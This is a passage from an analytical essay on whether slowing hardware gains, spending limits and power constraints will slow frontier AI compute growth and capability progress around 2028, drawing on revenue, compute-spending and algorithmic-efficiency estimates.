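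Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, lists its quarterly revenue for 2026 as $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Growth fell from 141% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Blodget estimates that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. You and Bye's figures support this estimate, since they put annualized revenue at $65 billion by the end of July, close to the annualized rate of about $67 billion for the whole third quarter. One slow quarter after such rapid growth is weak evidence of a lasting change.

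Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that the company has committed to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. If its spending rose steadily from the current rate and totaled $448 billion by then, it would grow by about 50% a year. That is closer to a minimum than a forecast, since Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, but its existing commitments are far too small to continue the fourfold trend.

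Some of the promised computing may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include cancellation rights. The industry analyst Nick Patience notes that up to $44.6 billion of computing from the cloud company Nscale depends on financing that is not yet in place. Anthropic may also cancel a $34.9 billion contract with another supplier, Lambda, which missed a lease deadline.

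Large developers can still raise money. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $81.3 billion, enough to pay for roughly two years of computing at its current rate of spending. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) had concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Smaller suppliers have more trouble raising money. Investors were demanding yields of around 15% on the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

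Developers can also increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as total supply.

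Quadrupling the total supply of computing each year would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, with price-performance growing 1.49-fold. Investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $19 trillion by 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and that spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

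Electricity and construction also slow the growth of computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-center power in 2025 and plans to have 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. If performance per watt improves by 40% a year, its computing power would grow fivefold in 2026, 2.7-fold in 2027 and about 2.2-fold in 2028. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, and Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about as long. Most of the capacity for late 2028 therefore has to be under construction by the end of 2026.

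These plans and trends suggest that growth in the leading developers' computing will slow to between two- and threefold a year by about 2028. If hardware price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, it would then account for 36% to 58% of that growth, so a hardware stall would slow the growth much more than it would today.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Better algorithms could replace some of the lost growth, because they let developers do more with the same amount of computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these algorithms have cut the cost of using AI. Neil Thompson, who had warned about the slowing of Moore's Law, co-wrote the paper.

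They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. They then fitted the results to

log(cost of the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c shows how quickly the cost of a given score changes. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. On tests of science and mathematics, the cost of a given score fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level each year. The result for software engineering was similar, but it rested on only 21 data points and was too uncertain to rule out no progress at all.

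Earlier estimates had ranged from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. The highest compared prices per token, which makes progress look faster because newer reasoning models produce far more tokens for each answer.

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the effect of algorithms from those of hardware and profit margins. Competition between hosting companies should keep the prices of these models close to costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the researchers attributed a threefold yearly gain to algorithms.

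If hardware contributes another 1.49-fold, the cost of a given level of performance falls about 4.5-fold a year. Without hardware gains, it would still fall threefold a year, or more than 240-fold over five years, so people who are satisfied with what current models can do would hardly notice the end of Moore's Law.

Developers of the most capable models would notice it much more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running their tests on new models stayed flat or rose, because larger models and longer reasoning used up the savings. The cost of reaching a given score fell unevenly, by about 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. One possible reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. If so, some of the cheapest performance depends on someone first paying for an expensive model.

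In 2026, computing became more efficient, but demand pushed prices up. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work, probably because newer systems have faster memory and links. Yet Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. It expects a shortage of computing to make the best models more expensive, but it also expects cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026.

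### Whether better algorithms need more computing

Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress only if researchers can keep finding them without using much more computing power. Researchers test new ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing power could slow algorithmic progress too.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure and found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

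In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, but each improvement makes the next harder to find. With a fixed amount of computing for experiments, progress in algorithms would slow down continually. In the long run,

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in computing for experiments

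Here λ measures how much extra computing speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If developers split their computing between training and experiments in a constant ratio, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. The trend suggests that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029, but with this slowdown it would do so in 2033. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. The researchers assumed that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so slower hardware progress would delay the milestones further.

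The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon grew roughly as a power of training compute, and a single exponent explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, although correcting for the amount of training data improved the fit. These results support the link between training compute and time horizon, but they don't test the model's assumption that better algorithms require more computing.

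Recent progress doesn't fit strict proportionality well. The website Globaia puts the current doubling time for AI's time horizon at four months. If computing alone explained the drop from seven months, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 17-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so something else must have contributed, such as training models to reason.

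A hardware stall would slow AI progress more if algorithms need more computing to improve. The table measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It starts from fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

| Scenario | Pace if algorithms improve 3× a year regardless | Pace if algorithmic gains depend on computing |
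|---|---|---|
| Spending grows, hardware improves | 100% | 100% |
| Spending grows, hardware stalls | 85% | 75% |
| Spending is flat, hardware improves | 55% | 25% |
| Spending is flat, hardware stalls | 41% | falls toward 0% |

As long as spending keeps growing, a hardware stall slows progress by only 15% to 25% on either assumption. If spending is flat, the outcome depends mainly on how algorithmic progress responds. Any slowdown there would take time to appear. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding computing and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current pace.

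AI systems that do research could make algorithmic progress depend less on growth in computing. Whitfill and colleagues show that when researchers' labor also matters, fast growth in labor can make up for slower growth in computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But agents run on chips, so cheaper computing would also make their labor cheaper.

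### AI progress in 2026

In December 2025, Dettmers expected perhaps one or two more years of scaling. That period ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so evidence from 2026 can only show whether a slowdown has begun.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, shows no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The record was 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 by November 2026. Assuming the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, its growth would slow from 14 points a year to between 10 and 12 if hardware stopped improving while spending kept growing, and to between 3 and 8 if spending stayed flat while hardware kept improving.

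The index also supports one of Dettmers's premises, that linear progress needs exponential resources, since it has risen in a straight line while training compute has grown exponentially. The evidence from 2026 does not show that those resources are running out.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the recent rise came from larger training runs. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that model was released in July 2025. Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is least certain for the period when Dettmers expected scaling to end.

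Reasoning training may account for much of the progress. In 2025 Nesov doubted that it would keep bringing large gains, citing a study in which it improved models' results when they had only a few attempts at each problem. The same models without this training did better once they had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The index has kept rising quickly in the year and a half since, which makes an early limit less likely, although better models to start from could explain part of the rise.
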